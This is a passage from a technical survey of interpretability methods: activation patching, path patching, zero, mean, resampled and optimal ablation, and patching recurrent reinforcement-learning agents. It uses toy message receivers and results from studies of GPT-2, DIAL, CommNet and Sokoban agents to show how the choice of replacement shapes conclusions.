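Restoring a component tests whether it is enough to bring back the original choice when the rest of the receiver has processed the counterfactual message. Inserting a component tests whether it is needed when the rest has processed the original message. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output after restoring as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. That would be wrong for the receiver that needs both units, because both carry the message, but restoring only one leaves the output unchanged.

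A high recovery doesn't rule out a role for other components either. A late component may recover the whole effect because earlier components had already passed information about the message to it in the original run.

The formulas show when the two directions agree. Inserting the reference activation lowers the score by

$$D(m,h(m)) - D(m,h(m^*)) = TE - NDE,$$

while restoring the original activation raises it by $NIE$. The two are equal only if $TE = NDE + NIE$, which Pearl shows for linear systems.

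Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared how the two directions rank attention heads. The rankings were almost the same when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In a task where the altered prompt replaced all the names, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. (Terminology varies here. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the result of inserting and "pure indirect effect" for the result of restoring, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect.)

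It also matters which run counts as the original. Kumarappan and Mujoo copy activations from the run without peer messages into the run with them, and describe this as restoring the clean answer. If the run with messages is treated as the original, they are inserting reference activations into it. This tests whether the messages' effect depends on the activations being replaced, but not whether the activations that the messages produced would change the answer by themselves.

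### Path patching

Changing a component also changes every later component that reads it. Suppose that in the linear receiver, $h_2$ copies $h_1$ instead of reading the message directly. The receiver's choices stay the same, but restoring $h_1$ now restores $h_2$ as well. The score rises from −3 to 2, a recovery of 5/6. Restoring $h_2$ or the direct path still gives 1/6 each, so the shares sum to 7/6, even though the receiver is linear, because the route through both units is counted twice.

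*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced *path patching*, which restricts the change to chosen connections. In this receiver, the experimenter can pass the restored $h_1$ to the output while $h_2$ still receives the reference value. The score is then 1, and the recovery is 4/6. The path from $h_1$ through $h_2$ accounts for 1/6 and the direct path for another 1/6, so the shares sum to one again.

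Pearl had defined such *path-specific effects* for causal models in general. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to compute them for any set of paths through a network. The method rewrites the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. An experimenter studying messages could then put the original message into some copies and the counterfactual message into the others.

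Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small supplies a missing name. In a typical sentence, Mary and John visit a store, and John then hands a drink to someone whom the model has to name. The correct answer is "Mary". Their altered sentences had three unrelated names. To test whether one attention head affects a later component directly, they used four runs:

1. Save the activations on the altered sentence.
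2. Save the activations on the original sentence.
3. Run the original sentence again with the chosen head set to its altered activation and all other heads frozen at their original ones. Record the input that the later component would now receive.
4. Run the original sentence once more, change only that input to the recorded value, and let everything after it compute as usual.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks any effect that passes through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so an effect that passes through an MLP counts as direct.

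Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found three heads that copy "Mary" to the answer, then four earlier heads that steer those three away from "John". In total, they identified 26 heads. When they replaced the activations of all other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the correct name. However, the list of heads doesn't explain how they work together. Disabling the three heads that copy the name reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The same backward search could trace a receiver's choice of door back to the heads that read the message.

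Path patching can also test an existing explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested an explanation of how two attention heads in a small transformer help it repeat earlier text. They sent the real input along the paths in the explanation and a random input along all other paths through these heads. The explanation scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% means it does no better than ignoring the two heads. Adding paths that the explanation had left out raised the score to 48.6%.

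### Probabilities or log probabilities

The studies also measured their outcomes differently. Vig and colleagues used a ratio of two probabilities, Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues mainly used the difference between two *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from each one, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log probabilities.

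Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this logit difference because a transformer adds its components' outputs together, so each output tends to change the difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value. The effect on a probability depends much more on the starting point. For example, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point in one case and 40 in another.

For the linear receiver, recovery measured by the probability of going left is 76% for $h_1$ and 8% each for $h_2$ and the direct path. These shares sum to 91% before rounding. The components contribute independently to the score, so the missing 9% comes entirely from converting the score into a probability.

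The same issue affects a result from Vig and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3, meaning that the ratio became 113.3 times as large. The effects of changing them one at a time summed to 4.0. Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that the neurons amplify one another's effects. But if thousands of neurons each multiplied the ratio by a factor slightly above 1, and the factors multiplied to 113.3, their separate effects would sum to about $\ln 113.3 \approx 4.7$. So a gap of this size can arise even if the neurons' effects add up on the log scale. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over sentences. Vig and colleagues also report that their findings held under other measures.

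Measuring probabilities can also miss components that work against an answer. Zhang and Nanda repeated part of the experiment by Wang and colleagues and found that the altered sentences had already reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so restoring a head that opposes that name could lower it by at most another 0.03. One such head lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold, but they did detect the head when they measured the difference in logits.

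That measure has its own weakness, because it rises if the preferred wrong answer becomes less likely for any reason. In the linear receiver, a patch that only disrupted the network and left both doors equally likely would move the score from −3 to 0, which would count as a recovery of one half even though the patch carried nothing from the message. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the log probability of each answer separately. The 4/6 from restoring $h_1$ is more convincing because the score passes zero, making the other door the more likely choice.

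The choice of outcome also determines whether a test traces a message's content or its arrival. Suppose the receiver can also wait and listen again, and one component makes it more likely to open a door when any word arrives. If this component raises the log probabilities of left and right equally, the difference between them stays the same, so using that difference to search for components that carry the content correctly excludes this one. To find this component, the experimenter would use a reference run with no message and compare the log probability of opening either door with that of waiting.

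## Zero, mean and resampled replacements compared

Every test described so far replaces the original message or activation, and the choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Sending zeros can make a receiver that ignores content look heavily influenced by its messages, while random messages can make one that always follows its messages look half as responsive as it is.

### Two receivers

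Suppose a sender tells a receiver whether a door is safe. The message $m$ is +1 for safe and −1 for dangerous, and the two are equally likely. The receiver either goes through the door or waits, and its *go-score* $D$ is the log probability of going minus the log probability of waiting. One receiver only registers that a message has arrived, and another follows the content:

$$D_{\text{arrival}} = 4|m| - 2, \qquad D_{\text{content}} = 3m.$$

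The arrival receiver has a score of 2 after either message, so it goes through the door 88% of the time. The content receiver goes through the door 95% of the time after "safe" and 5% of the time after "dangerous".

If the original message is +1, a zero message replaces it with 0, and so does a mean message, because +1 and −1 average to 0. The opposite message is −1, and a resampled message is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A noisy message adds a random number to the original. That number comes from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the messages, the same ratio Zhang and Nanda used when they added noise to word embeddings.

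| Replacement for +1 | Change in arrival receiver's score | Change in content receiver's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −3 |
| Mean | −4 | −3 |
| Opposite | 0 | −6 |
| Resampled (average) | 0 | −3 |
| Noisy (average) | +6.1 | 0 |

An experimenter who used only zero or mean replacements would conclude that the arrival receiver depends more on its messages than the content receiver does. The arrival receiver's shift of 4 is a real effect of the message's arrival if silence reaches it as a 0 and it has learned in training to wait when no message comes. If it never received a 0 in training, the shift only shows how its formula happens to extend to an unfamiliar value.

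The formulas can't score *no message* because they need some value of $m$. A network with a fixed message input also needs a value, so its programmer has to choose one to represent silence. Replacing a message with zero is the same as removing it only if that value is zero. A language model can run without the message, but its prompt is then shorter.

Resampling gives the right answer for the arrival receiver, whose score doesn't change. For the content receiver, half the draws repeat the original message and change nothing, while the other half lower the score by 6, so the average drop is 3. With ten equally likely messages, only a tenth of the draws would be repeats. An experimenter who wants to know how much a different message would change the choice should discard the repeats. The study of diffusion language models described earlier did something similar by using messages meant for questions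 with a different answer. Repeats should stay in the average when measuring how much the choice depends on which message happens to arrive.

When the original is −1, resampling raises the content receiver's score by 3 on average. The signed changes for the two originals would therefore average to zero, and the receiver would seem to ignore its messages.

The mean and the resampled message give the same result for the content receiver but not for the arrival receiver. If $m'$ is a message drawn from another case, the two tests measure

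$$D(m) - D(\mathbb{E}[m']) \quad\text{and}\quad D(m) - \mathbb{E}[D(m')].$$

The first expression uses the score for the average message, and the second uses the average of the scores. The two expressions are equal if the score is linear in the message, but they can differ if it isn't.

The opposite message replaces the true information with false information instead of only removing it. Removing the information with the zero message lowers the content receiver's score by 3, and the opposite message lowers it by another 3. Noise is the least reliable of the five replacements here. It raises the arrival receiver's score because large values of $m$ count as a louder message. The content receiver's average score stays at 3 because positive and negative noise cancel out, although the receiver's chance of going through the door falls from 95% to about 63%.

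### Zeroed, scrambled and shuffled messages

Setting trained agents' messages to zero can disrupt the receiver. Lowe and colleagues warned that this may happen even if the messages contained no useful information. In their matrix games, each symbol was a list of zeros with a single 1, so a list of all zeros was not a symbol.

Their definition of positive listening compares a message with zeros. It has the same weakness, because a receiver that the zeros merely disrupt would satisfy it. Their measure of the causal influence of communication avoids the problem by comparing only messages the sender might send. When there are too many to try, they suggest sampling a few from the sender's policy, which amounts to resampling.

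When Lowe and colleagues scrambled messages during training, they drew each replacement uniformly from all the symbols. This breaks the link between message and situation, but it also makes rare symbols as common as frequent ones. *Shuffling* instead randomly reassigns the existing messages among the test cases, so each message appears exactly as often as before but usually in a different case.

Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, shuffled messages in a guessing game. The sender saw an eight-bit number and sent one symbol. The receiver saw the last $k$ bits and had to give the whole number. They shuffled the messages across all 256 numbers but left the receiver's bits unchanged. Without help from the sender, a receiver can guess the missing bits correctly with probability $2^{-(8-k)}$. (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite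 sign, which would give probabilities above one.) After shuffling, accuracy was very close to this limit for every value of $k$.

The repeats explain why accuracy doesn't fall to zero. Trained senders transmitted little more than the missing digits, so with one digit missing there are about two kinds of message, and a shuffled message is right about half the time.

When the receiver saw all eight digits, the sender's messages still carried a good deal of information about the number, but shuffling them hardly reduced accuracy. Kharitonov and colleagues concluded that the receiver ignored them. As in the matrix games, this is positive signaling without positive listening. Replacing the messages with zeros would have given less clear evidence, because a drop in accuracy could have meant either that the receiver used the messages or that zeros were an unfamiliar input.

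### Messages that have no average

Averaging messages is straightforward only when they are numbers. If a network represents "left" as (1, 0) and "right" as (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), which represents neither word. The receiver can process this input but never had to learn how to respond to it. Longer texts are harder still to average because the third word of one message may have a different function from the third word of another.

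Researchers can use several substitutes. They can average the embeddings at each position, but the resulting vectors don't correspond to any word. They can write a neutral message of the same length, such as "one of the doors is safe". This is an ordinary input, but it has its own content, and a receiver may take it to mean that the sender doesn't know which one. They can also resample many messages and average the receiver's scores, which keeps every input a real message but answers the resampling question instead. Latent messages are already vectors, so they are easy to average, but the average may not resemble anything the sender produces.

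### Messages that contradict what the receiver sees

A resampled message is always a real message, but it may never normally occur with the receiver's current observation. Suppose the receiver in the hallway with two doors can see that the left-hand door is bricked up. A truthful sender never says "left" then, but a message drawn from all cases will be "left" half the time. The receiver's reaction to such a contradiction may reveal little about how it normally uses messages.

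The remedy is to draw the replacement only from cases in which the receiver observed the same thing. This removes the contradictions and also changes the result. The receiver from earlier sections hears a noise that places the danger correctly 85% of the time, and its score changes by 6 when the message changes from "left" to "right". Drawing from all cases changes its score by 3 on average. If the noise agrees with the original message, only 15% of the messages from cases with the same noise differ from the original, so the average change is 0.9. If the noise disagrees, 85% differ, and the average change is 5.1. The average over all cases is 1.53, about half the figure for unconditional draws. This smaller figure measures how much the choice depends on the part of the message that the noise doesn't predict.

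Conditional drawing sometimes leaves nothing to test, because the only possible replacement is the original message. This happens in the guessing game with all eight digits visible, where the trained sender always gives the same symbol for the same number, so each observation occurs with only one message. The shuffled messages could contradict what the receiver saw, but the receiver answered correctly anyway, so the contradiction didn't matter. If accuracy had fallen, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

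### Replacing activations inside the receiver

Experimenters can use the same replacements on a component's activation, and removing a component's influence this way is called *ablation*. They have to substitute some value because later layers need one, but it is harder to tell which values are ordinary inside a network.

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed increasing numbers of units from image networks, setting each unit either to zero or to its average over the training images. Setting units to zero did significantly less damage. They note that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes is likely to harm a network drastically, but they don't explain why the average did more damage here.

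A likely explanation is that the networks' activation function turns every negative value into zero. A unit that outputs 0 on nine pictures out of ten and 10 on the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes. The average is therefore an unfamiliar input, as (0.5, 0.5) was for the two words, while zero is the unit's usual value.

This doesn't carry over to every component of a transformer, since zero may not be a special value for some of them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared replacing the activations of units involved in grammatical judgements with zeros and with their averages. In five families of models, including Llama and Mistral, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. These models' average activations were almost zero, so the two methods did nearly the same thing. In GPT-2, whose averages often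 differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how later layers of a language model compensate when an earlier layer is ablated, and argued for replacing the ablated layer's activations with resampled ones. Zeroing a layer is simple, but most language models are not trained with zeroed layers. Resampled activations come from a real input, so they are more likely to keep properties that later layers rely on, such as a few activations with extremely large values. The experimenter can also exclude the effect of topic or sentence pattern from the test by drawing only from inputs that share it with the original.

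The drawback is that a single draw gives little information. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts for each test. On average, the replaced layer contributed almost nothing directly to the model's preferred next word, but its contribution varied substantially between draws. They also stress that using the average activation is different from averaging the effects of many activations. The two expressions for messages above differ in the same way.

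Resampling an activation can also make the receiver's activations inconsistent with each other. If one component takes its value from a run with "right" while all the others still reflect "left", later layers receive a combination that may never occur naturally, even though each activation is realistic by itself.

### Adding noise or swapping words

Zhang and Nanda also tested noise and swapped words on a task in which GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John visited a store and that John gave someone a drink, then has to name the recipient. They either added noise to the second "John" or changed it to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer.

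The two methods identified different sets of attention heads. With noise, a head that detects repeated names appeared to work against the correct answer, which looks wrong because Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

The reason may lie in the heads that copy the name to the answer. In ordinary sentences, they put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the word kept this pattern but directed it at the other name. Noise split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John", a pattern the model doesn't normally produce. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that steer the copying heads towards the correct name, recovery was 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Noise had apparently done more than remove the information about who gave the drink.

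They call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise. They still recommend swapping words, and using noise only where the tokens don't line up or the word has no natural counterpart. In a message, replacing "left" with "right" is a suitable swap.

Which word the experimenter changes also matters. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three copying heads, whereas changing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every technique. The copying heads handle the names themselves, and the second "John" mostly determines which name they choose. Likewise, an experimenter who alters a message containing several facts will trace only the facts that differ between the two versions.

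### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage done by a replacement into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the information about the current input that the original activation carried to later layers. *Spoofing* is the effect of whatever the replacement passes to those layers instead. It may make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or disrupt later computation by being inconsistent with the outputs of other components. Only deletion reflects how much the network depends on the component's information.

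To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\pi(x,a),\, \pi(x))\big].$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the network's normal output on input $x$, $\pi(x,a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. The constant is found by starting from the average and adjusting it step by step. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

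The two receivers illustrate the idea if we replace the message instead of an activation and let $L$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the content receiver, the best constant is 0, and the loss is 0.50 nats, all because the receiver no longer knows whether the door is safe. Resampling raises the average loss to 1.36 nats, and the extra 0.86 is due to spoofing, since the receiver is confidently wrong half the time. For the arrival receiver, the best constant is +1 or −1, and the loss is zero because every real message has the same effect.

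Li and Janson tested the method on the same name task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. By definition, these figures can't exceed 100%, but they could have been much higher. If spoofing accounts for the difference, most of the damage measured with the usual methods comes from the values the experimenter inserted.

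Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual sentences, in which only the names changed. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the best constant, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the average and 0.590 for zeros. Counterfactual sentences keep spoofing low because they change so little. But someone has to construct a suitable pair for every task, and Li and Janson note that this may be impossible for some tasks.

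Replacing a component's activation with the best constant measures only how much the network relies on the activation's changes from input to input, so a low loss doesn't mean that the component is dispensable. If a component always has the same activation, the best constant is that activation and the loss is zero, even if the network would fail without the component. Replacing the activation with zeros would reveal that the network needs the component.

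### Do findings survive a change of ablation?

Researchers often use ablation to test a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that they believe carries out a task. They can remove the circuit and see whether performance falls, or keep the circuit and replace everything else, which gives a score called *faithfulness*. Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their circuit for the name task by replacing the outputs of the other heads with averages.

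*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated that test with resampled activations and got systematically lower faithfulness. The difference was statistically significant when the experimenters replaced whole components but not when they replaced only connections. Faithfulness under mean replacement also rose with the number of sentences in the mean, which fits the first result because a mean over one sentence is a resampled activation. The paper suggests that the original researchers might have found a different circuit if they had used another method.

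Different circuits may still reflect the same mechanism, however. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a text-copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Circuits found with common words differed in structure from those found with rare words, and repeated searches on the same kind of word also gave different circuits. Yet connections found for only one kind of word also improved performance on the others. The researchers varied the words but not the ablation, so the result bears only indirectly on the choice of replacement.

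Several studies from 2026 checked their results with a second kind of ablation, and the results were usually similar when only a few components were removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with means. On arithmetic, it fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points respectively. The differences between the two methods are within the variation between samples of test questions.

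Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a larger comparison across six tasks and five models. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under zero and mean replacement correlated at 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their main conclusions held under both methods. Neither study included resampling in its comparison, and agreement between zero and mean replacement is weak evidence where the means are close to zero anyway.

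The choice of replacement matters far more in tests that keep only the circuit than in tests that remove it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the selected components scored 81% with zeros, 74% with averages and 75% with resampling. Keeping those components and replacing everything else preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampling.

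For example, suppose the message "left" gives a score of 2.5, with 1 from the selected component and 1.5 from all the others. Replacing the selected component's activation with zero lowers the score to 1.5, and replacing it with the activation from a run with "right" lowers it to 0.5. Both scores are positive, so the receiver still goes left. If we instead keep only the selected component and set the others to zero, the score is 1 and the receiver goes left, because nothing offsets the component's small contribution. If the others take their activations from the "right" run, the score is −0.5 and the receiver goes right.

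*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for attention heads that help language models with low-resource languages, found a similar pattern. Removing the heads it selected did the most damage, whether they were replaced with zeros or averages. But in one model, a comparison set of heads that did little when removed had high faithfulness when all other heads were set to zero. The paper suggests that this may have removed interfering heads. High faithfulness under zero replacement is therefore poor evidence that a set of components can carry a message's content by itself.

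### Which replacement for which question

Testing a receiver both with no message and with a different real message separates the effect of getting a message at all from the effect of its content, as in the earlier tests on language models. This works only if the receiver sometimes got no message during training.

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Does a message's arrival matter? | No message, or zeros if zeros stand for silence |
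| Does the choice depend on which message arrives? | Resampled or shuffled messages |
| Does the message matter beyond what the receiver already sees? | Messages resampled from cases with the same observation |
| Can the content reverse the choice? | The opposite message |
| Which components carry the difference between two messages? | Activations from a run with the other message |
| How much does the receiver need a component's information about the current case? | The best constant, or the average as a cheaper approximation |
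| What does a component contribute in total, including any part that never changes? | Zeros, with the risk of disrupting later layers |
| Where does a particular input matter, if it has no natural counterpart? | Noise, as a last resort |

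## Reinforcement-learning agents that communicate

Reinforcement-learning agents usually keep acting after a message arrives. Over that time, the message's effect can move from one unit to another, and the actions it causes can change what the agent sees and hears next. Patching such an agent therefore requires choosing a time step as well as a component, and deciding whether the agent's actions should affect what it sees and hears during the test.

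### Where a message enters the network

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), in which messages have an input network of their own. At each step an agent gets an observation $o_t$, the messages $m_{t-1}$ that the others sent one step earlier, its own last action $u_{t-1}$ and its own index number $i$. Small networks and lookup tables turn each of these into a list of 128 numbers, and the agent adds the four lists together:

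$$z_t = E_o(o_t) + E_m(m_{t-1}) + E_u(u_{t-1}) + E_i(i).$$

Two recurrent layers combine $z_t$ with their previous states. A final network then computes the agent's next message and a value for each action.

Before the sum, $E_m$ contains nothing but the message, so restoring all of it only checks the code. After the sum, every unit mixes all four inputs. If two runs differ only in the message, however, the difference between them is still $E_m(m) - E_m(m^*)$, whatever the receiver observes. This stops being true in the recurrent layers, which are non-linear, so the search for components starts there. (A separate input network doesn't make the later layers a separate communication module, which would need tests of its own.)

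The same hidden layers produce the action values and the outgoing message, so patching them can change both what the agent does and what it sends next. This arrangement led Lowe and colleagues' agents to send informative symbols that no agent used.

During training, DIAL's messages are noisy real numbers, which lets the receiver's errors adjust the sender's weights. After training, the sender converts each number to 1 if it is positive and to 0 otherwise. A 0 is an ordinary message, so replacing a 1 with a 0 sends the opposite bit rather than silencing the sender.

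CommNet, an early design by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, has no separate message at all. As Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, describe it, each agent computes a hidden state from its observation and passes that state to the others. With $N$ agents, receiver $a$ averages what it gets,

$$c^a = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b \neq a} h^b,$$

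and computes its next hidden state from $h^a$ and $c^a$. The agents can repeat this exchange several times before they act.

A CommNet sender's hidden state is also its message, so overwriting that state changes the sender's own action too. To change only the message, the experimenter has to alter the copy that enters the receiver's average. Averaging also dilutes each message. Among three agents, replacing one message moves the average by half the difference between the old and new messages, but among 24 agents the average moves by only 1/23 of that difference. The total effect may then be too small to use as a denominator. Exchanging two senders' messages leaves the average unchanged, so it has no effect even on a receiver that relies heavily on the average.

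Useful information can still survive the averaging. Vanneste and colleagues trained three agents to report how many of the others had the same label as themselves. When the number of possible labels rose from 3 to 24, performance fell by only 0.7% for agents that averaged the messages, compared with 12.6% for agents that used attention to weight them. The researchers concluded that the averaging agents had learned an encoding, based on exponential and logarithmic functions, that keeps important information from being lost in the average.

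### Patching across time steps

To patch a recurrent receiver, an experimenter first records an episode with the original message, including all observations, all other messages and the receiver's own actions. The experimenter then replays this record with one message changed to get the reference run. Patching then works as before, one time step at a time. DIAL's action scores estimate future reward, so the decision score is the difference between two action values instead of two log probabilities. Its sign still shows which action the receiver prefers.

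Suppose the receiver in the hallway with two doors gets its message at step 1, listens at steps 2 and 3, and then chooses. One unit, $a$, stores the message, and another, $b$, accumulates evidence for the left-hand door:

$$a_t = 0.5a_{t-1} + m_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + a_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad D = 2b_3.$$

The message is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right" at step 1, and $m_t$ is 0 after that. The evidence from the noise is $x_t$. If the noises at steps 2 and 3 point to different doors and cancel out, the score is 3 after "left" and −3 after "right". Restoring each unit's "left" activation in the run with "right" gives the following recoveries:

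| Step | Restore $a$ | Restore $b$ | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, message arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, first noise | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3, second noise and choice | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At step 2, unit $a$ has passed on only part of the message's effect. At step 3 it still has a value of 0.25 in one run and −0.25 in the other, so a probe could decode the message from it perfectly, but restoring it makes no difference because the choice depends only on $b$. An experimenter who patched only the last step would find $b$ and miss $a$, which stored the message first. Recoveries from different steps shouldn't be added together, since they measure the same effect at different points.

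Copying $b$ at step 2 also copies the noise it has accumulated. This is harmless here because both runs contain the same noise. An activation from another episode would contain different noise, so the change in score would no longer measure the effect of the message alone.

In this example, $a$ always keeps half its value, but DIAL's recurrent layers have *gates*, which use the current input and the previous state to set how much of the old state to keep. A later observation may therefore preserve the message in one episode and erase it in another. The message can also affect the gates, changing how the receiver stores later messages. The experimenter needs to repeat the test over many episodes to see how much the result depends on the observations that follow the message.

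### Frozen replay and continued episodes

In the test above, the receiver's inputs come from a recording, so its actions have no consequences. This *frozen replay* isolates the decision, because any change in the score must come from the change in the message or the hidden state. In DIAL, the recording must also include the receiver's own last action, since that is one of the network's inputs.

A frozen replay becomes less realistic once the receiver would have acted differently. Suppose a patch makes the receiver open a door at step 2. At step 3, the recording still supplies a noise that the receiver would never have heard after opening the door. The score at step 2 is a fair measure of the decision, but the score at step 3 is based on events that would not have followed from it.

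The alternative is to let the episode continue after the change. A different action then leads to different observations, and the sender may respond with different messages. This measures the change's effect on the outcome, which can be much larger or smaller than its effect on the first decision.

For example, suppose that the left-hand door is safe and that the receiver steps towards one door before opening it. It follows a message 95% of the time. If it starts towards the wrong door, the sender sees this and says "left", and the receiver turns back 95% of the time. If it starts towards the safe door, the sender stays silent and the receiver opens that door. Now compare a first message of "left" with a first message of "right":

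| Outcome | First message "left" | First message "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First step is towards the left-hand door | 95% | 5% |
| Receiver opens the left-hand door, sender's recorded silence replayed | 95% | 5% |
| Receiver opens the left-hand door, sender free to react | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The first message nearly reverses the first step but changes the final outcome by only 4.5 percentage points, because the sender corrects the mistake. An experimenter who measured only success in continued episodes might conclude that the receiver barely uses the message. In the middle row, the receiver's actions have consequences but the sender's messages stay as recorded. Comparing this row with the last one shows how much the sender's reaction reduces the message's effect.

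Other environments magnify small changes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes onto targets, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Continued episodes also vary by chance, so the experimenter should start both versions with the same random seed and average over many episodes. Even then, the same random numbers may determine different events once the two versions diverge.

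### Replacing learned symbols

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, changed the messages between trained agents while holding the receiver's state and the task fixed. The sender saw a private label, and the receiver had to identify it from the message alone. The agents earned a reward only when the receiver answered correctly, so ignoring the message could not be the best strategy.

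Across six training runs, with 100,000 decisions in each, the receiver was correct 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled message and 50.0% with no message. Replacing the message changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average, and by at least 0.997 in every run. This is a *matched-support* intervention, the study's term for one that compares only cases that are comparable under both messages. The reported overlap was 0.943.

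The change of 0.998 presumably comes from comparing only messages for different labels. With two labels, about half of all shuffled messages would still carry the right label, so the average change over all of them would be about 0.5.

Earlier versions of the experiment failed in ways that show why the controls matter. In the first game, both agents did best by always taking the same action, so they had no reason to communicate. In another version, a control meant to hide the label left the same information in an image. That version also had a continuous path that let information bypass the learned symbols. The redesigned game hid both the label and the image in the control condition, and Liu also checked for private channels between the agents.

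Even the redesigned game seemed to fail after 79 training updates. The receiver was right half the time, and changing the message had an estimated effect of 0.0009, indistinguishable from zero. A run with 12,500 updates succeeded, so a null result may mean only that the agents needed more training.

The final result is strong evidence that the receiver uses the content of these symbols. But Liu didn't patch the receiver's network, so the experiment doesn't show which units carry that content. It also doesn't show how a receiver combines a message with other evidence, because this receiver had no useful observation of its own.

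### Editing a recurrent agent's plans

Other researchers have changed the internal states of recurrent agents that don't exchange messages. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a single agent that plays Sokoban. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. They trained probes to predict from these activations whether the agent would step onto a square later in the episode, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

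They then used the probes to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. Until the agent or the box had made its first move along the long route, they also added a vector for the direction of that move. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, counting rotated and reflected versions, and used randomly initialised probes of similar strength as a control.

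| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes worked much better on average, especially for the agent's own route. But the random baseline is imprecise. For the agent's route, the baseline's standard deviation was 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of random probes, so some random vectors must have worked far more often than others.

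These were continued episodes, so the success rates describe whole routes, not single decisions. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan that the probes decode also changes after the edit, which suggests that the agent formed a new plan and wasn't just pushed off the old route.

The method adds vectors taken from probes, whereas activation patching uses activations from another run of the agent. It shows that changing activations along these directions can control behaviour, but not that a particular input normally produces changes of that size. To check this in a receiver, an experimenter could compare a probe's vector for "left" with the change in the receiver's state when "left" replaces "right".

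### Partners who can see each other

Multi-agent studies come closer to communication, but their agents may influence each other without sending messages. *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) compared interacting mice with pairs of artificial agents. In each artificial pair, an explorer tried to visit new tiles and a chaser tried to block it by colliding with it. Each agent had a recurrent network of 256 units and could see part of its surroundings.

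Zhang and colleagues looked for directions along which activity in the two networks varied together. They removed the top ten directions from the chaser's activations before it computed its action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, stayed farther away from it and kept it in view less of the time. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen activity caused no significant decline.

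The agents had no message channel, so the disrupted components concerned social behaviour in general. The most strongly shared direction carried stronger information about the partner's behaviour than the network as a whole did, but the agent got this information by watching its partner. The chaser needed these directions to pursue its partner, but the experiment did not test whether an agent that receives messages would process them in similar components.

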